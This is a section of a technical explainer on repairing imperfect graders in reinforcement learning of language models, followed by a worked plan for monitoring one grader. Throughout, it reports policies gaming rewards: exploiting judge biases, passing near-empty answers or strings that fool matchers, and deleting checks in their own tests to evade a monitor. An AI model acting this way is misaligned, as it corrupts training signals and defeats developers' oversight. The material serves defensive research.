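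Researchers can test a detection method by planting an error and seeing whether the method finds it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases to see when a policy began to exploit them. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases, starting after 68 to 478 steps, so a 50-step pilot run would have missed all six. An AI agent that audited the runs without seeing the judge flagged all six.

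A repair can shrink the gap between grader and oracle just by slowing training, so the protocol in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also tracks the full training reward to check whether the policy is still learning.

### Re-checking the answer key

Gupta and Joshi found only one remedy that worked for wrong entries in an answer key, which was to check the entries again. To save time, reviewers can start with entries where strong models disagree with the key. In the earlier example, the model is right on 95% of questions and the key on 92%. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 12.6% of questions, and reviewing those questions uncovers every error in the key.

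However, this method misses any error that the model also makes. Suppose a quarter of the key's errors are popular misconceptions that the model repeats. The review then cuts the key's error rate from 8% to 2%, but the remaining errors are all ones the model is likely to repeat. Adding more models is of limited help because they were trained on much the same text.

Letting models correct the key is also risky. Zhu and Kang could safely use GPT-5 Pro to clean their set of wrong labels because they only removed entries. If a developer instead writes the model's answers into a key, training will reward any mistakes among them. When reviewers can't agree on an answer, dropping the question is safer, though this will remove some of the hardest questions.

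### A second opinion on rejected answers

Fixed rules mostly err by rejecting right answers. *TinyV* uses a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the answers that the rule rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. They also note that *TinyV*'s false positive rate is unreported.

That rate matters because a second checker can do more harm than good. The rule in the MATH-500 comparison accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its J was 0.90. Adding a second checker with the error rates of the language model in that comparison would reduce the share of right answers rejected to 1.7%, but 33.6% of wrong answers would be accepted and J would fall to 0.65. This checker would have to accept fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers to raise J at all.

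### Training the matcher to resist exploits

Zhao and colleagues made their matchers harder to fool by training them to reject worthless answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually does little more than state the task, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They then fine-tuned two models on these and 160,000 ordinary examples.

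The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, accepted almost none of the ten near-empty test responses, although its training data included none of them. It still agreed closely with human graders (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The larger model accepted a single comma as the answer to about 5% of one set of questions. Simpler defences, such as asking an ordinary judge to reason first or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. The researchers tested the hardened matchers only on fixed responses, so a policy trained against them might still find other weaknesses.

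Li, Wu and Liu used a hardened judge in training, in experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe. They hardened the judge by searching for short strings that fooled it and fine-tuning it to reject them. Over ten runs, the mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. The mean probably fell further because a few collapsed runs had inflated it. Hardening also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. However, another search found new strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

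### Updating the grader alongside the policy

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept training the grader, a small reward model that scored each response against the recorded answer, while the policy learned. At each step, a strict rule picked out a correct response, a language model rewrote it to end in a wrong answer, and the grader learned to score the original above the rewrite. The rule was suitable for picking correct responses because 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, even though it missed 37% of all correct ones.

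Without these updates, the policy learned to fool the matcher at around step 120, and its training reward jumped to nearly 1. The policy's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 54.9% before training to 29.2% at the end. (The paper gives this final average as 38.9%, which doesn't match the five scores.) With the updates, the average rose to 58.0%. But training on the strict rule alone reached 57.5%, so running a second model added only half a percentage point.

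A standard accuracy test would hardly have distinguished the matcher that failed from the one that held up. The first, which was never updated, scored 89.4% on *VerifyBench*, and the second, which was updated during training, stayed near 89.7% throughout. The updates depend on the rule finding a correct response, so they would stop if the policy ever submitted only exploits.

### Correcting for known error rates

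If a matcher's errors are random and developers know how often they occur, they can correct the rewards instead of the matcher. The expected reward is FPR + J × true reward, so on average

(reward − FPR) / J = true reward

For the language-model matcher above, an accepted response would earn +1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. Right responses, which the matcher accepts 83.8% of the time, would then average 1, and wrong ones would average 0. Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO has compared the responses in a group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. As J shrinks, the corrected rewards grow larger and training becomes noisier.

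A variant of this correction needs only the matcher's false negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. When the matcher rejected certain formats, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real matchers, the gains over a rule were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Neither correction can fix a wrong answer key, because accepted responses still get a higher reward than rejected ones. If the key wrongly says "copper", that answer still gets a higher reward than "silver". When Zhu and Kang used the variant on BIRD, the database-query set with many wrong entries, the models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected entries. One model did significantly worse than it did with plain GRPO.

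### Using an oracle for some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums, alternating between a faulty checker and a perfect one. When the faulty checker alone made performance plateau, using the perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to let the models keep improving, though more slowly. When the faulty checker alone made performance collapse, using the perfect one every ten steps only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the perfect checker every second step.

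In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so the policy learned only on the steps with the perfect checker.

A program can check arithmetic almost for free, but expert judgment is expensive. With 256 responses per step and 500 steps, using the oracle every tenth step requires 12,800 verdicts, and using it every second step requires 64,000. At $4 each, the price of checking one biography by hand in *FActScore*, the verdicts would cost about $51,000 or $256,000. Once the oracle supplies rewards, it is no longer an independent measure of accuracy, so developers would need another.

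Choosing questions carefully might reduce the cost of labeling. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that started without an answer key, in which the researchers bought labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers selected the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Removing what the policy learned from hacks

Another obvious repair, penalising any hack that a monitor detects, can teach the policy to hack in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an arithmetic game. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returns both its solution and the program that tests the solution, so it can cheat by weakening the test. The monitor could detect only one trick, replacing the test with one that always passes. When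 the researchers penalised that trick, Qwen3-8B stopped using it, and the monitor no longer detected any cheating. But in about 26% of its responses, the model instead deleted the check that each number appears only once.

Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and controls which weights each response updates. It freezes the original network and adds two small sets of weights, "retain" and "forget". A response that the monitor flags updates only the forget weights, while any other response updates both. After training, developers delete the forget weights. Flagged responses still earn their full reward, so the policy gains nothing by evading the monitor.

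Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its responses. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way. In a version of the game that doesn't allow cheating, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. In a comparison run with the same extra weights, flagged responses updated both sets of weights, and the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion. The other tricks probably never spread during training because the detected trick already earned full reward.

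The method has several weaknesses. If a policy only cheats during training, it produces no honest work to learn from. Useful skills can end up in the forget weights and be lost when those weights are removed. The method also normally includes extra training with the forget weights switched off, on tasks that discourage or don't allow cheating. Without this training, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of six toy environments. For truth matching, a monitor could flag lists of guesses or near-empty answers, but without access to the truth it couldn't flag a false answer that matches a false entry.

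### Where each repair was tested

| Repair | Errors it was tested on | Where it was tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-checked answer key | Wrong entries | Training, 7 to 685 billion parameters | Expert time |
| *TinyV* | Right answers that a rule rejects | Training, mathematics | 6% more time per step |
| Matcher trained on worthless answers | Near-empty responses | Fixed responses only | 20,000 extra examples |
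| Judge trained on discovered exploits | Strings that fool the judge | Training, one policy and judge | Repeated searches for exploits |
| Grader updated during training | Weaknesses of a reward model | Training, 1 and 1.5 billion parameters | Training a second model |
| Correction for error rates | Random and format errors; failed on wrong entries | Training | Measuring the error rates |
| Oracle on some steps | Planted errors in sums | Training, 1.7 and 7 billion parameters | Oracle grades 10–50% of steps |
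| GRAFT | Hacks that a simple monitor partly detects | Training, up to 8 billion parameters; 32 billion only when imitating recorded solutions | A monitor and extra training |

Re-checking the answer key is the only repair supported by evidence from very large models. Gupta and Joshi found no single repair that works against all three kinds of error (random, systematic and exploitable), so developers will probably need to combine several.

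### A plan for one grader

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 20,000 short history questions. The matcher is a fixed rule, and a small language model rechecks the answers that the rule rejects.

Before training, two strong models from different families answer every question. People review every entry where either model disagrees with the answer key. They also review 300 entries where both models agree with the key, since misconceptions shared by the key and both models would appear only there. If all 300 are right, the error rate among such entries is probably below 1%.

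Next, an oracle grades 1,000 of the starting policy's own answers and finds 400 right and 600 wrong. The matcher has accepted 372 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so J is 0.93 − 0.02 = 0.91. Even with a J this high, someone should still read the 12 false positives. If they have nothing in common, they will probably act like random noise. If ten of them give two dates, such as "1847 or 1848", the policy could learn to give two dates on every question. With 512 responses per step, about five such answers would be rewarded per step, which is more than enough for the pattern to spread. The developer adds a rule that rejects answers with more than one date, tries some blank and near-empty answers on the matcher, and measures again. The measured error rates also help set the penalty for wrong guesses.

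During training, the policy answers the same 300 held-out questions every 25 steps, and both the grader and the oracle score the answers. The results might look like this:

| Step | Match rate | Accuracy | Wrong but accepted, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 52% | 1% |
| 200 | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| 300 | 72% | 60% | 16% |

With 300 questions, the drop in accuracy from 62% to 60% could easily be chance, but the rise in accepted wrong answers from 6 to 48 could not. The developer stops the run, reads the 48 answers, repairs the matcher and restarts from step 200. A KL penalty may slow this drift, but it doesn't replace the check. The developer also tracks answer length and the share of refusals, which can reveal a collapse early. Over 500 steps, the oracle checks need 6,000 verdicts, about 2% of the 256,000 that the training grader gives.

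The oracle's score for the chosen version is slightly too favourable because the developer used the oracle to choose it. People should therefore grade the final model on questions written after its training data ended. The developer should also train a copy of the starting model rewarded only for correct format, to see how much of the gain came from format alone, and repeat the experiment with a model from another family. Finally, the developer should use the oracle to measure the matcher's error rates again on the trained policy's answers. If the matcher now accepts 10% of wrong answers instead of 2%, the developer should repair it before anyone uses it to train another model.
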